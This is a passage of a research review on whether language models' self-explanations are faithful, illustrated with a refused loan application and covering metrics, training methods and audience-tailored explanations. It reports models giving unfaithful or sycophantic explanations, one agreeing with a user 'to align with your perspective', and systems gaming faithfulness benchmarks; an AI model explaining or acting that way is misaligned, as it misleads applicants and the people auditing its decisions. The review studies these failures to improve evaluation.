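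This limit mostly does not apply to a loan decision, because a one-word output such as "refused" has very low complexity. "The model refuses this application with a probability of exactly 97%" would count as completely faithful, although it contains no reasons. The theorem also does not establish how good a partly faithful explanation can be, which is the only kind a lender is likely to send.

### Scoring short and long explanations

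Explanations have to be selective, so a test of faithfulness should check that they include what mattered and leave out what didn't. The basic word-insertion test checks only the first, since its score is the share of answer-changing words that the explanations mention. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) show in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* that a model could get a perfect score by answering at random and repeating the whole input as its explanation. The copy would always contain the inserted word, but it wouldn't tell the reader which words mattered.

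Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models from 13 families by inserting adjectives and adverbs into three sets of common-sense and language questions, with 20,000 insertions per set. In one case, adding "greyish" before "building" raised the probability that Qwen 2.5 72B gave to one answer from 0.2% to 93.8%, but the model's explanation didn't mention "greyish".

The correlational counterfactual test, or CCT, also includes insertions that make little difference. It measures the correlation between whether an explanation mentions an inserted word and how far the word shifted the probabilities of the possible answers. Mentioning every word doesn't raise the score, because the mentions then don't vary with the words' impact. A simpler version, phi-CCT, records only whether the answer changed, so it works with commercial models whose probabilities aren't available. It accounted for 92% of the variance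 in CCT scores across the experiments, compared with 9% for the basic test.

If T is the share of answer-changing words that the explanations mention, F is the share of the other words that they mention, and k is the number of answer-changing words divided by the number of others, then

phi-CCT = √k (T − F) / √[(kT + F)(k(1 − T) + 1 − F)]

Suppose researchers insert 100 words, of which 10 change the answer, and ask a model for explanations in a short style and a long one:

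| | Short style | Long style |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-changing words mentioned | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Other words mentioned | 9 of 90 | 54 of 90 |
| Basic test | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| phi-CCT | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| phi-CCT with the same mention rates but 50 words of each kind | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The long style scores higher on the basic test, which doesn't count the 54 irrelevant mentions against it. The short style scores higher on Phi-CCT because 4 of the 13 words it mentioned had changed the answer, compared with 9 of 63 in the long style. This advantage disappears when half the inserted words change the answer, even though the model selects words exactly as before, so the ranking depends partly on which words the researchers chose to insert.

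Siegel and colleagues propose a third measure, F-AUROC, to remove this dependence. They ask a model for explanations at five levels of detail, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and plot T against F for each. They add the points that any model could reach by mentioning nothing or everything, and measure the area under the outer boundary. A score of 0.5 means mentions carry no information about impact, and 1 is perfect. In the example, a model that can write in only one of the styles would score 0.65, and one that can write in both would score 0.725. The proportion of answer-changing words does not affect the score.

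F-AUROC is therefore the best of these measures for comparing models, but it doesn't help a lender choose between a short letter and a long one. The lender needs T and F themselves, and has to judge how much each kind of error matters. A missing reason could deprive the applicant of the chance to correct it, while an irrelevant detail takes only a little time to read.

The choice of metric also affects the published results. For Qwen 2.5 72B, prompts for concise explanations scored higher than prompts for comprehensive ones on both CCT and phi-CCT. But few insertions changed the model's answer (only 1.4% on one set of questions). When answer-changing words are this rare, correlation penalizes irrelevant mentions much more than omissions, so the result is weak evidence that concise explanations serve readers better.

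The evidence for an effect of model size is more convincing. Within the same family, larger models scored higher on F-AUROC than smaller ones. In the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models could mention more of the important words without mentioning more of the unimportant ones, so their explanations were more faithful at a given level of detail. Training models to follow instructions made the length of their explanations adjustable but didn't clearly improve the trade-off between including important words and leaving out unimportant ones.

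The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and Mayne and colleagues later found no clear trend among the leading commercial models. Most of the study's questions also had one obvious line of reasoning, so plausible reasons were likely to be faithful too.

All these scores also miss reasons that duplicate one another. If a bad credit score is enough for refusal, adding the word "large" before "debt" may not change the answer, even if the debt would have been enough by itself. The tests would then count a mention of the debt's size as unnecessary, although an applicant who repaired only the credit score would be refused again because of the debt.

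### Which omissions mislead

An omission does the most harm when readers guess what is missing. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about an AI that scored requests for a higher credit card limit. Participants saw three kinds of explanation, one at a time: SHAP values, a counterfactual and a chart of how the score would change as one feature varied. They generally read the stated information correctly, but when asked for something an explanation didn't contain, they often made up a plausible answer without realizing it. Some inferred the feature's importance from the shape of the curve in the chart.

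Xuan and colleagues call these explanations "leaky" because reading them correctly requires details they leave out. Giving participants more explanations, through a dashboard or a chatbot, didn't reliably correct the mistakes. The researchers therefore built a chatbot that points out when a question goes beyond the current explanation, explains why the reader's inference doesn't follow, and supplies an explanation that answers the question. In an online study with 316 people, this chatbot significantly improved participants' ability to recognize unsupported conclusions.

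This suggests testing any omission by whether the missing factor would change what the reader predicts or does. A lender could give two groups of similar readers the same explanation, except that only one group's version includes the factor, and then ask both groups to predict the model's decisions on related applications and choose a next step. If the group without the factor makes worse predictions or chooses a worse next step, the omission is misleading. If the groups respond alike, the omission is harmless for those readers.

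The chatbot's explanation would probably fail because it omits debt. An applicant with $10,000 in savings might keep the money if told only about credit score and income, but use it to pay off debt if told that debt counted too. Omitting employment would be harmless for an applicant who plans to stay in the same job, but not for one about to resign.

The test covers actions as well as predictions because knowing about a small religious bias could change what an applicant does, even though it would hardly improve anyone's predictions. An applicant who knew that the bias had changed the decision in their case might file a complaint instead of trying to raise their credit score.

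When a lender has to leave out a factor, it can at least add a few words to say so, as in "These were the two largest reasons, and others also counted against you." This stops the applicant from assuming that the list is complete and gives them a reason to ask for the rest.

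## Training and evaluating for several requirements together

Developers have no record of a model's true reasons, so they cannot give it correct explanations to imitate. They can measure some of what affected its answers and reward explanations that match. For this they can use attributions, the effects of inserted words or hints, another model's predictions, or preferences that researchers have built into the model. All of these are signals of faithfulness, so explanations could get worse on the other requirements without anyone noticing.

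### Matching explanations to attributions

In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) trained a model to favour explanations that draw on the same words as its answer. The model answers a multiple-choice question, and an attribution method scores each word of the question by its effect on the answer. The model then writes five explanations, and the method scores the same words by their effect on each explanation. Rank correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores agree. It is 1 when they rank the words in the same order and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The researchers trained the model to prefer the explanation with the highest correlation to the one with the lowest.

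They used two small Llama models, with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters, and four sets of questions about common sense and school science. On one common-sense set, with LIME as the attribution method, training raised the 8B model's average correlation from 0.18 to 0.21. Models trained on one set also improved on two others, by about 0.02. In a check on a Qwen model, the scores of the best and worst explanations barely changed and the median fell slightly. Training the 8B model only to copy the best explanations, without the worst for comparison, reduced its average to 0.11.

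The gains mostly disappeared when the researchers measured them with a different attribution method. LIME and a second method agreed on the best of five explanations about 20% of the time, as expected by chance. Admoni and colleagues argue that the models didn't just learn LIME's quirks, because another measure of agreement also improved. But that measure used the same attributions, so its improvement is weak evidence for their claim.

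To check plausibility, three graduate students rated 80 explanations, half of them from trained models, on a three-point scale. The average was 2.92 for the original models and 2.88 for the trained ones. A large drop in plausibility is therefore unlikely, but the original explanations were already so close to the maximum that there was little room to measure an improvement. If every student rated every explanation, the difference amounts to about five ratings out of 120 being one step lower, which could easily be chance. The students were also told to ignore outside knowledge and the other possible answers, and nobody tested whether the explanations helped them do anything.

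Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used attributions to write explanations for training models. They hid each word of a text in turn and chose the one whose removal most reduced the probability of the model's answer. If the model had classed "I hate waking up early" as negative, the explanation might be "hate". The models learned to give such explanations in three styles: naming the word, blanking it out, or replacing it to reverse the answer. An explanation passes the researchers' test if making the change it indicates changes the model's answer.

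The models were two versions of Tulu 2, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They judged the sentiment of social media posts, whether one sentence follows from another, and the topic of news headlines. Training raised the pass rate in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and style. On sentiment, the larger model's pass rate rose from 14% to 26% for naming words and from 30% to 60% for replacing them. Even the explanations that the models learned from often failed. On sentiment, only 30% to 34% of those that named words passed, because removing one word often doesn't change the answer.

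Learning one style of explanation often improved the others. Training the larger model to name words on the sentiment task also improved its naming on the other two tasks by 4 to 7 percentage points, but blanking out and replacing words transferred poorly to new tasks. Doi and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy, but their figures show that learning to name words lowered both models' accuracy by about 22 points on news topics and 8 to 16 points on the sentence task.

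### Rewarding explanations that pass a test

The word-insertion test can also supply a reward. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, trained models to mention an inserted word only when it had changed the answer. The reward is

r = 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and the insertion changed the answer, or if neither is true; otherwise r = 0

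In half the training cases, the inserted word had changed the answer, so a model that always or never mentioned the word would be right only half the time. The researchers repeated the experiment with inserted opinions, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", instead of single words.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on questions about social situations and about whether one sentence follows from another. Training raised the models' low scores on phi-CCT, the correlation between mentioning an insertion and being influenced by it, to 0.54 and 0.40 for inserted words and to 0.66 and 0.61 for inserted opinions. If half the insertions influenced the model and errors were equally common in both halves, 0.66 would mean that the model correctly mentioned or omitted the insertion about 83% of the time. Scores reached 0.69 on datasets that the models hadn't trained on. The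 paper gives identical figures for opinions in another experiment, where models only had to say whether an insertion had changed their answer, so one set may be a copying error.

Training on one kind of insertion hardly helped with the other. Llama reached 0.18 on opinions after training on words, but training on opinions didn't help it with words. Qwen showed no transfer either way.

Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions affected the models' answers before training began and didn't update the record as the models changed, so a model could earn a reward for mentioning a word that no longer affected its answer. The researchers acknowledge that some of the gain may come from the models' decisions shifting to match the old record. Explanations also became shorter, especially when they didn't mention the insertion. The researchers measured neither plausibility nor readers' preferences,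 so it is unclear whether the shorter explanations were easier to use or left more out.

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) used simulatability as the reward. A model answers a question that contains a hint, and a second model reads its chain of thought and predicts what the first would have answered without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to acknowledge the hint until the second model predicts correctly, up to a limit of ten rewrites. Training then makes the successful rewrite more likely and the original reasoning less likely.

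In one example, a woman asks if she was wrong to eat the doughnut her husband was saving, and the user suggests that she wasn't. Before training, the model agreed with the user without mentioning the suggestion. After training, it reasoned that most people would disapprove, but wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and agreed anyway. Its explanation was more faithful, but its answer was just as sycophantic. A loan applicant could use an admission like this as grounds for a complaint.

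The score combines the share of influenced answers that the second model detects with the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly clears:

score = √(share detected × share cleared)

The score rose by 31 to 48 points on four datasets for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. On one of them, detection rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Training also worked for hints the models had not been trained on, and a smaller model improved by 28 to 47 points on three new datasets. But when hints counted against an answer instead of for it, the score rose only from 53% to 57%. A lender's model may well be given both kinds of hint, since a note in a file can count for or against approval.

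The gains were much smaller for ordinary changes to a question, such as asking about a different substance. Predictions became about 2 points more accurate, and on two of the four datasets this was because the model's answers had become more predictable, not because its reasoning was more informative. Skill with hints didn't transfer to these changes, or vice versa. The method usually lowered the model's own accuracy by 1 or 2 points. Explanations stayed about the same length, averaging 133 words instead of 137, whereas reinforcement learning without rewriting increased the average to 187.

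### Building in reasons that researchers know

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, got closer to having true explanations by setting a model's reasons themselves. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices for 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each character gave random weights to five features, and the models saw only examples of the choices. They then used the models' later choices to estimate the weights the models were actually using, and compared these with the weights the models reported.

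The correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. Training the models on correct reports for half the characters raised it to 0.74 and 0.75 for the other half. Training also raised the correlation for new characters whose preferences the researchers had never taught, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. The result for new characters matters more to a lender, which doesn't know its model's weights in advance. But a correlation of 0.7 accounts for only about half the variation in the weights, and Plunkett and colleagues tested only choices based on a few weighted features.

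*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo et al., 2025) trained a separate copy of a model to explain the original. The training examples came from tools that examine the model's internal activity or remove part of its input, such as a hint, and record how the answer changes. A copy generally explained the original better than a different model did, even a more capable one, although close relatives of the original sometimes did as well as the copy. A lender could use a separate explainer to improve its explanations without changing its decision model or the decisions that model makes.

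### When a model learns the test

All these methods except the one with built-in preferences turn a test or measuring tool into a target. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) warns that a score can be a good guide to quality at first but stop being one once developers build systems to raise it. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) gives an extreme example. Some faithfulness tests hide the words that an explanation cites and check how the model's output changes. The researchers wrapped a model in a simple program that exploited its handling of these altered inputs. Faithfulness scores rose almost to the maximum, although the answers and explanations on the original inputs did not change.

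None of the trained models is known to cheat like this. But their gains generally carried over to new datasets better than to new kinds of test, which suggests that they partly learned the test. Doi and colleagues, whose models did improve across styles, looked for signs of a fixed trick and found that one model cited words like "hate" for sentiment and names like "Iraq" for news. That model wasn't giving a single stock answer, but it may have learned only which words usually matter in each task, and nothing about how it makes its own decisions.

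Suppose a developer trains a loan model to acknowledge inserted words and other people's opinions. A proper held-out test would use different kinds of changes, such as pairs of real applications that differ in income, religion or writing style. Someone other than the developer should choose the pairs and include facts that count against approval as well as for it. They should measure again which differences change the trained model's decisions, and check that those decisions are still accurate. They could also repeat Mayne and colleagues' swap of explanations between models, to test whether the model had only learned to guess what usually matters in loans. Finally, applicants should try using the explanations.

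### Scoring several requirements at once

Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025), in *LExT*, combine plausibility and faithfulness into one score for explanations of medical answers. If P is plausibility and F is faithfulness, both between 0 and 1, the score is their harmonic mean:

LExT = 2PF / (P + F)

The LExT score is the harmonic mean of plausibility and faithfulness, so it falls closer to the lower of the two. On questions about pain treatment, Google's Gemma 7B scored 0.79 for plausibility and 0.23 for faithfulness. Its LExT score was 0.36, while an ordinary average would have been 0.51.

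But P and F are ordinary averages. Plausibility is the average of correctness, which mostly measures similarity to an expert's explanation, and consistency across repeated or reworded questions. A model that repeated the same irrelevant sentence every time would therefore get about 0.5 for plausibility. All six models scored at least 0.96 for consistency on both sets of questions.

The faithfulness score is the average of three tests. The first checks whether the explanation can answer questions that another model derived from it, which measures coherence more than faithfulness. The second rewrites the explanation to support the opposite answer and checks whether the model's answer changes, so a suggestible model scores well. The third removes key words from the input and checks whether the model then answers "Unknown". This test comes closest to measuring what the answer depended on, and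 Gemma scored zero on it for the pain questions. The medical model Meditron scored 0.59, but Shailya and colleagues note that it tends to answer "Unknown" by default.

LExT covers more requirements than most of the training studies, but still leaves out half of them:

| | What the researchers measured | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| Shailya and colleagues | Faithfulness, plausibility, and truthfulness indirectly through similarity to expert explanations | Contrast with a foil, comprehensibility, contestability |
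| Admoni and colleagues | Agreement between attributions, plausibility in a small check, truthfulness of answers | Truthfulness of explanations, contrast, comprehensibility, contestability |
| Doi and colleagues | Faithfulness, including whether counterfactuals reverse the answer | Plausibility, truthfulness, comprehensibility, contestability |
| Cheah and colleagues; Hase and Potts | Faithfulness and length | Plausibility, truthfulness, contrast, comprehensibility for people, contestability |

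Adding the missing requirements to one average could hide a low score on any of them. Suppose a refusal letter scores 0.9 for plausibility, 0.9 for comprehensibility, 0.8 for contrast and 0.2 for faithfulness. Its average is 0.7, the same as a letter that scores 0.7 on everything. The first letter is clear and convincing and answers the applicant's question, but it probably gives the wrong reason. Its strengths make the applicant more likely to believe it, and an applicant who did might pay off a debt that had nothing to do with the refusal.

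A harmonic mean would lower the first letter's score to 0.47, but the lender still couldn't tell from that number what was wrong. The scales may not be comparable either, since uninformative explanations score 0 on phi-CCT but 0.5 on F-AUROC. Separate scores with a minimum for each are safer, although someone has to justify the minimums.

Training has the same weakness if the reward adds together scores for plausibility and faithfulness, because a model can make up for losses in one with gains in the other. Training on human preferences can already make explanations less faithful. Developers could avoid some of these trade-offs by training for different qualities separately, as with correctness and tone.

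### Explanations as arguments to weigh

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging explanations by their actionability, meaning how well they help people make informed decisions and act on them. For example, a doctor could ask a language model for the evidence for and against several diagnoses before deciding. The model would give the doctor arguments to weigh, not an account of how it reached a conclusion. Several models could also argue for different views. Researchers could test such a system by checking whether doctors made more accurate decisions, overrode good advice less often or recognized when they needed a second opinion.

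The proposal still requires explanations to be faithful. Herrewijnen and colleagues write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon" and call actionability a complement to faithfulness, not a substitute. But they also reject most existing faithfulness tests for self-explanations, so anyone who accepted both positions would have trouble establishing that any self-explanation was safe to use. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest having language models put the output of more faithful methods into words, with a step to verify the result, but they don't test any part of their proposal.

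Their condition also seems too strict for the doctor. If a model generates the argument that a patient's blood test is inconsistent with a diagnosis, the doctor can check the test and judge the argument on medical grounds, whether or not it influenced the model. Readers can judge an argument this way when they are making the decision, can check the facts and know enough to weigh them. They also need to see the arguments on the other side, because a selection of true facts can mislead.

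A loan officer who decides an application from scratch is in the same position as the doctor, but one who reviews a model's refusal needs to know whether the stated reason caused it. Suppose the explanation cites a debt of $10,000 and the officer finds that the applicant has already repaid it. If the debt caused the refusal, the refusal should probably be reversed. If the model refused for another reason and the debt was just a plausible one to cite, correcting the file may not change the decision. To find out, the officer has to rerun the model with the corrected file, or use a system that calculates its decision from the stated arguments, as an argument graph does.

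The applicant depends even more on faithfulness. They can check whether they owe $10,000 and argue that the amount is too small to justify a refusal. But if they plan to repay the debt and apply to the same lender again, they need to know whether the model will decide differently once the debt is gone, which they can't learn by judging whether the debt justifies a refusal. Someone who suspects discrimination also needs to know what caused the model's decision, because a good argument for refusing the loan doesn't show that the lender refused it for that reason.

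## Fitting an explanation to its reader

The applicant may want to know why the lender's model refused the loan, and so may a loan officer deciding whether to uphold the refusal, a regulator auditing it, or a developer who suspects a fault in the model. Herrera argues that a single explanation for everyone can mislead some readers and exclude others. But if the lender writes several versions, they can contradict one another, and each reader normally sees only one.

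### What four readers need

Herrera lists four audiences, with the goals and the style of explanation that suit each. His examples come from medicine, hiring and legal software, but the list carries over to the loan:

| Reader | Goals and style in Herrera's list | What the reader needs to know about the refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant (his "end user") | Comprehension, reassurance and consent, through analogies and simple reasons | Which facts counted, whether they are correct, and what might change the result |
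| Loan officer (his "expert") | Confidence and informed action, through causal chains, highlighted inputs and signs of uncertainty | Whether the refusal is sound enough to uphold |
| Regulator | Accountability and fairness, through audits, counterfactuals and logs | What the model did with this file and with comparable ones |
| Developer | Finding errors, through attributions and tests that remove parts of the input | Whether the −0.15 for debt reflects a real pattern or a fault |

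Some of this suits a patient better than a borrower. Reassurance may help someone decide about a scan, but an applicant who was refused a loan may have good reason to doubt the decision. Herrera also lists signs of uncertainty only for the expert, as does *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2025). But an applicant who reads that $43,000 would probably bring approval needs to know whether anyone tested that figure. The loan officer could at least ask someone to rerun the model.

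Herrera also uses a simpler division from Biecek and Samek's *Explain to Question not to Justify* (2024). RED explanations help specialists research, explore and debug a model. BLUE explanations serve people who use a model or receive its decisions, such as a bank customer with a credit score, and concern responsibility, legal issues, trust and ethics. Biecek and Samek's main complaint is that researchers neglect RED explanations, partly because reviewers demand user studies even for tools that only developers will see.

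Biecek and Samek describe good RED explanations as faithful and actionable, and good BLUE ones as simple and easy to understand. They call this pattern typical and accept that many applications mix the two types. Taken literally, though, it would mean that developers get faithful explanations and applicants get simple ones. Biecek and Samek also expect a BLUE explanation to help people accept or challenge a decision, and a simple but unfaithful one could lead an applicant to challenge the wrong thing.

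The loan officer and the regulator are harder to place. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) uses two shades of blue for readers with different amounts of expertise, so the loan officer and the applicant would both be blue, but in different shades. Herrera groups auditors with developers under RED and regulators with citizens under BLUE. The colours describe purposes better than they describe people, because a regulator who investigates discrimination has a BLUE purpose but needs RED material, such as the results of rerunning the model on altered applications.

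### What may change and what may not

A lender can reasonably change the vocabulary, the format, the selection of details and the foil to suit the reader. It shouldn't change which factors mattered, whether each one helped or hurt, or how certain any of this is. Suppose the lender has only Herrera's four attributions and hasn't rerun the model:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| For the loan officer | "SHAP values: credit score 580, −0.35; income $25,000, −0.25; debt $10,000, −0.15; employment length, +0.10. No reruns with other inputs." |
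| For the applicant, permissible | "Your credit score of 580 counted most against you. Your income and your debt also counted against you, and your time in work counted in your favour. We haven't tested what would have led to approval." |
| For the applicant, impermissible | "You were close! Your debt was the main thing holding you back, so once you've paid it off you should be approved." |

The permissible version drops the decimals and the name of the method, but its readers would name the same main reason as readers of the original. The impermissible version focuses on debt because the applicant can do something about it, but it presents the smallest of three negative factors as the largest and promises a result that nobody has checked. It is also friendlier, and some applicants would probably prefer it.

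Choosing which factors to mention needs the most care, because readers may conclude that an omitted factor did not matter. A lender can put debt first for an applicant who wants practical advice, as long as it also says that credit score and income counted for more in the decision.

The correct reason for a decision can depend on the foil, the alternative with which the decision is compared. With the lender that refers borderline scores to a loan officer, the debt was the reason the file never reached the officer, and the credit score was the reason the applicant didn't get the loan. An officer asking about the referral and an applicant asking about the loan should therefore get different answers. Each answer has to state its comparison, or anyone who sees both will conclude that the lender misled one of them.

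### What the listener already believes

In *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026) start from counterfactual explanations but argue that a definition of a good explanation must also account for the listener's prior belief in each fact the explanation could offer.

The same true statement can be a good explanation for one person and a poor one for another. Suppose that either a better credit score or a higher income would have led to a loan applicant's approval. The applicant knows that they earn $25,000 but believes that their credit score is 710, when it is actually 580. The score is presumably the better thing to tell them, because they already know their income. A loan officer who has read the file knows both numbers and may learn more from hearing how heavily the model weighs them.

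Mahon and colleagues argue that the outputs of language models are difficult to explain well, and the loan example illustrates some possible reasons. A conventional scoring model uses a short list of inputs, most of which the applicant has some opinion about. When a language model processes the whole application, its answer may depend on the formality of a covering letter or on something it absorbed in training. The applicant probably has no prior belief about such facts and may not accept that they mattered, even when told. To explain its answer, the model has to estimate what the applicant believes from a few lines of chat. It also has to identify which facts would have changed its answer, which models did badly in experiments by Mayne, Kearns and colleagues.

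A person's beliefs are a less reliable guide to whether they need an explanation. According to *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020), people need one when their beliefs didn't lead them to expect the prediction. By that standard, someone with heavy debts who expected to be refused a loan needs no explanation, even if the model refused them because of their postcode. The paper treats whether the applicant guessed the bank's reasons correctly as a separate question. But it also requires a fair explanation to reveal any prejudicial factors that affected the person, which protects applicants who wrongly think they know the reason.

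### Training correctness and tone separately

*LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (Cheng, Wang and Ghose, 2026) presents a system for mortgage decisions that writes to either a loan officer or an applicant, as specified in the prompt. The model, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, first reasons privately, then writes its message, and finally approves or denies the application.

Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two add-on modules. The first was rewarded when the decision matched the real lender's. The second was rewarded for messages to applicants that an American eighth-grader could read and that contained polite expressions such as "thank you". Messages to loan officers use only the first module, while messages to applicants use both. The modules were separated to change the tone without changing the decisions.

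The researchers report that tone training left decisions essentially unchanged, because the F1 score stayed at 0.893. F1 combines precision (the share of the model's approvals that were correct) with recall (the share of good applications that it approved), and it ignores correct refusals. Precision fell from 0.898 to 0.830 while recall rose from 0.889 to 0.967, and the two changes cancelled out. The last two rows below follow from these figures and the reported accuracy:

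| Messages to applicants | Before tone training | After tone training |
|---|---|---|
| Average reading grade | 9.4 | 6.0 |
| F1 score | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| Accuracy | 84.0% | 82.5% |
| All applications approved | about 75% | about 88% |
| Approved among those the real lenders denied | about 31% | about 62% |

Tone training therefore made the model much more lenient. This is probably because the model decides after writing its message, so training that makes the message warmer can also affect the decision. The system still approved about 75% of applications in its messages to loan officers, so the officer and the applicant would have received different decisions on at least 13% of applications. A lender could avoid this by settling the decision before the message is written, but the model would then sometimes have to explain a refusal to an applicant it would otherwise have approved.

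Three loan professionals preferred the trained system's messages to the original model's in 24 of 30 comparisons, and online raters acting as applicants did so in 418 of 536. Cheng and colleagues expected the training to tie the messages to the decisions, since the model writes the message before making the decision. They didn't test this for either audience, though they could have changed a fact that a message cited and checked whether the decision changed.

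### One prediction for several audiences

*ProfileXAI*, by Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues (2025), explains medical predictions to three preset types of reader: machine-learning engineers, experts in the subject and people without technical knowledge. For each case it chooses among SHAP, LIME and a method that produces short rules. A language model then explains the result to the chosen type of reader, using relevant documents.

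Corrales and colleagues measured the faithfulness and stability of the attributions before the language model turned them into prose, so a mistake that appeared only in the text for non-technical readers would not have affected the scores. No people took part. A language model simulated each type of reader and rated that reader's satisfaction, with averages between 3.5 and 4.1 out of 5. These ratings can't show whether the explanations suited real readers.

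*Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks the text written for each audience. The system, XstrAI, explains predictions of diabetes and stroke to patients, clinicians and data scientists. It stores the prediction and its SHAP values in a fixed record, along with a profile of the reader. One language model plans the explanation, a second writes it, and a third compares it with the record and can trigger up to two revisions. In one stroke case, the third model flagged a draft for a patient that listed hypertension and gender as reasons for a positive prediction when both had counted against it.

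The researchers compared XstrAI with a single prompt that simply told a model who the reader was. Another language model then extracted the factors from each text, so that the researchers could compare their direction and order with the SHAP values. A score of 1 means complete agreement:

| Reader | Direction, single prompt (Qwen) | Direction, XstrAI | Order, single prompt (Qwen) | Order, XstrAI |
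|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Data scientist | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| Patient | 0.992 | 0.698 | 0.961 | 0.789 |

The two systems were almost equally accurate for clinicians and data scientists. Large losses occurred only in the explanations for patients, the readers least able to notice them. Part of the change in order was deliberate, because XstrAI moves factors that patients can influence, such as body mass index, up the list and factors such as age down. There is no similar justification for losing the direction of a factor's effect. The measure may count vague directions as disagreements, as it seems to do with the numerical values that XstrAI withholds from patients, so the missing 30% may not all be reversals. But a patient who can't tell whether a factor raised or lowered the risk still lacks important information.

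Three leading language models, acting as judges, ranked XstrAI's texts for patients as the most suitable for their audience, although those texts were the least accurate about whether a factor raised or lowered the risk. Musicco and colleagues estimate that XstrAI would beat the single Qwen prompt about 84% of the time. Five lay readers rated XstrAI's texts 4.2 out of 5 for understandability, but nobody checked whether the readers could say which factors had raised the risk.

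Musicco and colleagues tested faithfulness to SHAP values, and neither Cheng and colleagues nor Corrales and colleagues tested the faithfulness of each audience's text. None of these experiments tested whether a language model that makes a decision itself gives its real reasons to every audience. Existing methods could test this with little change. Researchers could run Mayne, Kang and colleagues' simulatability test once with the loan officer's version and once with the applicant's. If the applicant's version led to worse predictions about similar cases, the adaptation would have removed important information.

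### Experts and lay readers notice different errors

Suppose a chatbot tells a loan applicant, "Your debt-to-income ratio of 40% was too high." This figure is wrong because it divides the applicant's total debt of $10,000 by a yearly income of $25,000, whereas lenders divide monthly debt payments by monthly income. If the applicant repays $250 a month out of about $2,083, the ratio is 12%. A loan officer would notice the mistake immediately, but the applicant might find the technical term convincing.

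Cheng and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Before training, their model matched the real lenders' decisions only 63% of the time, worse than approving everyone. Loan professionals gave its explanations 2.2 out of 5 for how well they fitted the decision and the file. Lay raters online gave its messages to applicants 4.2 for fairness and 3.8 for reasonableness. The two groups read different texts and answered different questions, so the size of the gap means little, but the lay raters don't seem to have noticed how poor the decisions were.

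In a small survey for *PONTE* (2026), another system that adapts explanations, four people with a background in economics or finance were also less satisfied than nine computer scientists. But experts aren't always harder to please. In Musicco and colleagues' study, clinicians reported more trust in their explanations than lay readers did in theirs, with averages of 4.1 and 3.0.

A lender could ask loan officers to check the applicants' versions as well as their own. The officers would catch the wrong ratio, but they couldn't tell from their knowledge of lending whether the model had used the debt.

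### Telling readers what they want to hear

A system that adapts to people's beliefs may end up confirming them. *Using LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users* (2024) draws on social science to argue that people are dissatisfied with explanations that conflict with their beliefs. Language models also tend to agree with opinions that users express. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this tendency, known as sycophancy, as another way for explanations to depart from a model's real reasoning.

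A chatbot can mislead an applicant by agreeing with them, even if everything it says is true. If the applicant writes "I suppose it was my debt?", the chatbot can truthfully reply that the debt of $10,000 counted against them. The applicant then feels sure of the reason but has learned nothing about the credit score, which counted for more than twice as much. Under Mahon and colleagues' definition, the applicant's mistaken belief would be a reason to mention the score. A chatbot that aims for satisfaction has an incentive to leave it out.

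Researchers could test whether a reader's suspicions change the explanation by having a model explain one refusal to several simulated applicants, each of whom suspects a different cause. The wording may vary, but the main reason should stay the same. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* doesn't test this, because its prompts contain no opinion from the user. The test matters most for systems that learn from feedback. *PONTE* updates a profile of each reader's preferences as they respond, but it also checks that the numbers are right and that nothing required is missing. Without such checks, a reader who dislikes hearing about their credit score could gradually train the system not to mention it.

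### Guessing who the reader is

The systems of Cheng, Corrales and Musicco all receive instructions that specify the type of reader, but an ordinary chatbot often has to infer it from the way someone writes. An accountant who types carelessly may get a simplified answer, which does little harm if they can ask for the full one. Inferences based on age, sex or race are more dangerous, because the reader is unlikely to know that other people receive a different explanation.

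Van den Bulck and colleagues measured such differences in their narratives, which address the person directly. They generated each narrative with the person's protected attributes included, left out, or swapped for those of another group. The decision model hadn't used these attributes, so no narrative should give them as reasons.

In its explanations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 told 38% of rejected non-white law school applicants, and 12% of rejected white ones, that race and gender had played no part in the decision. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the 38% fell to 10%. The statement was true, but it took up space in an explanation limited to 250 words. Explanations for non-white applicants covered 14.7% of the secondary features in their files when the researchers included race, and 28.0% when they left it out.

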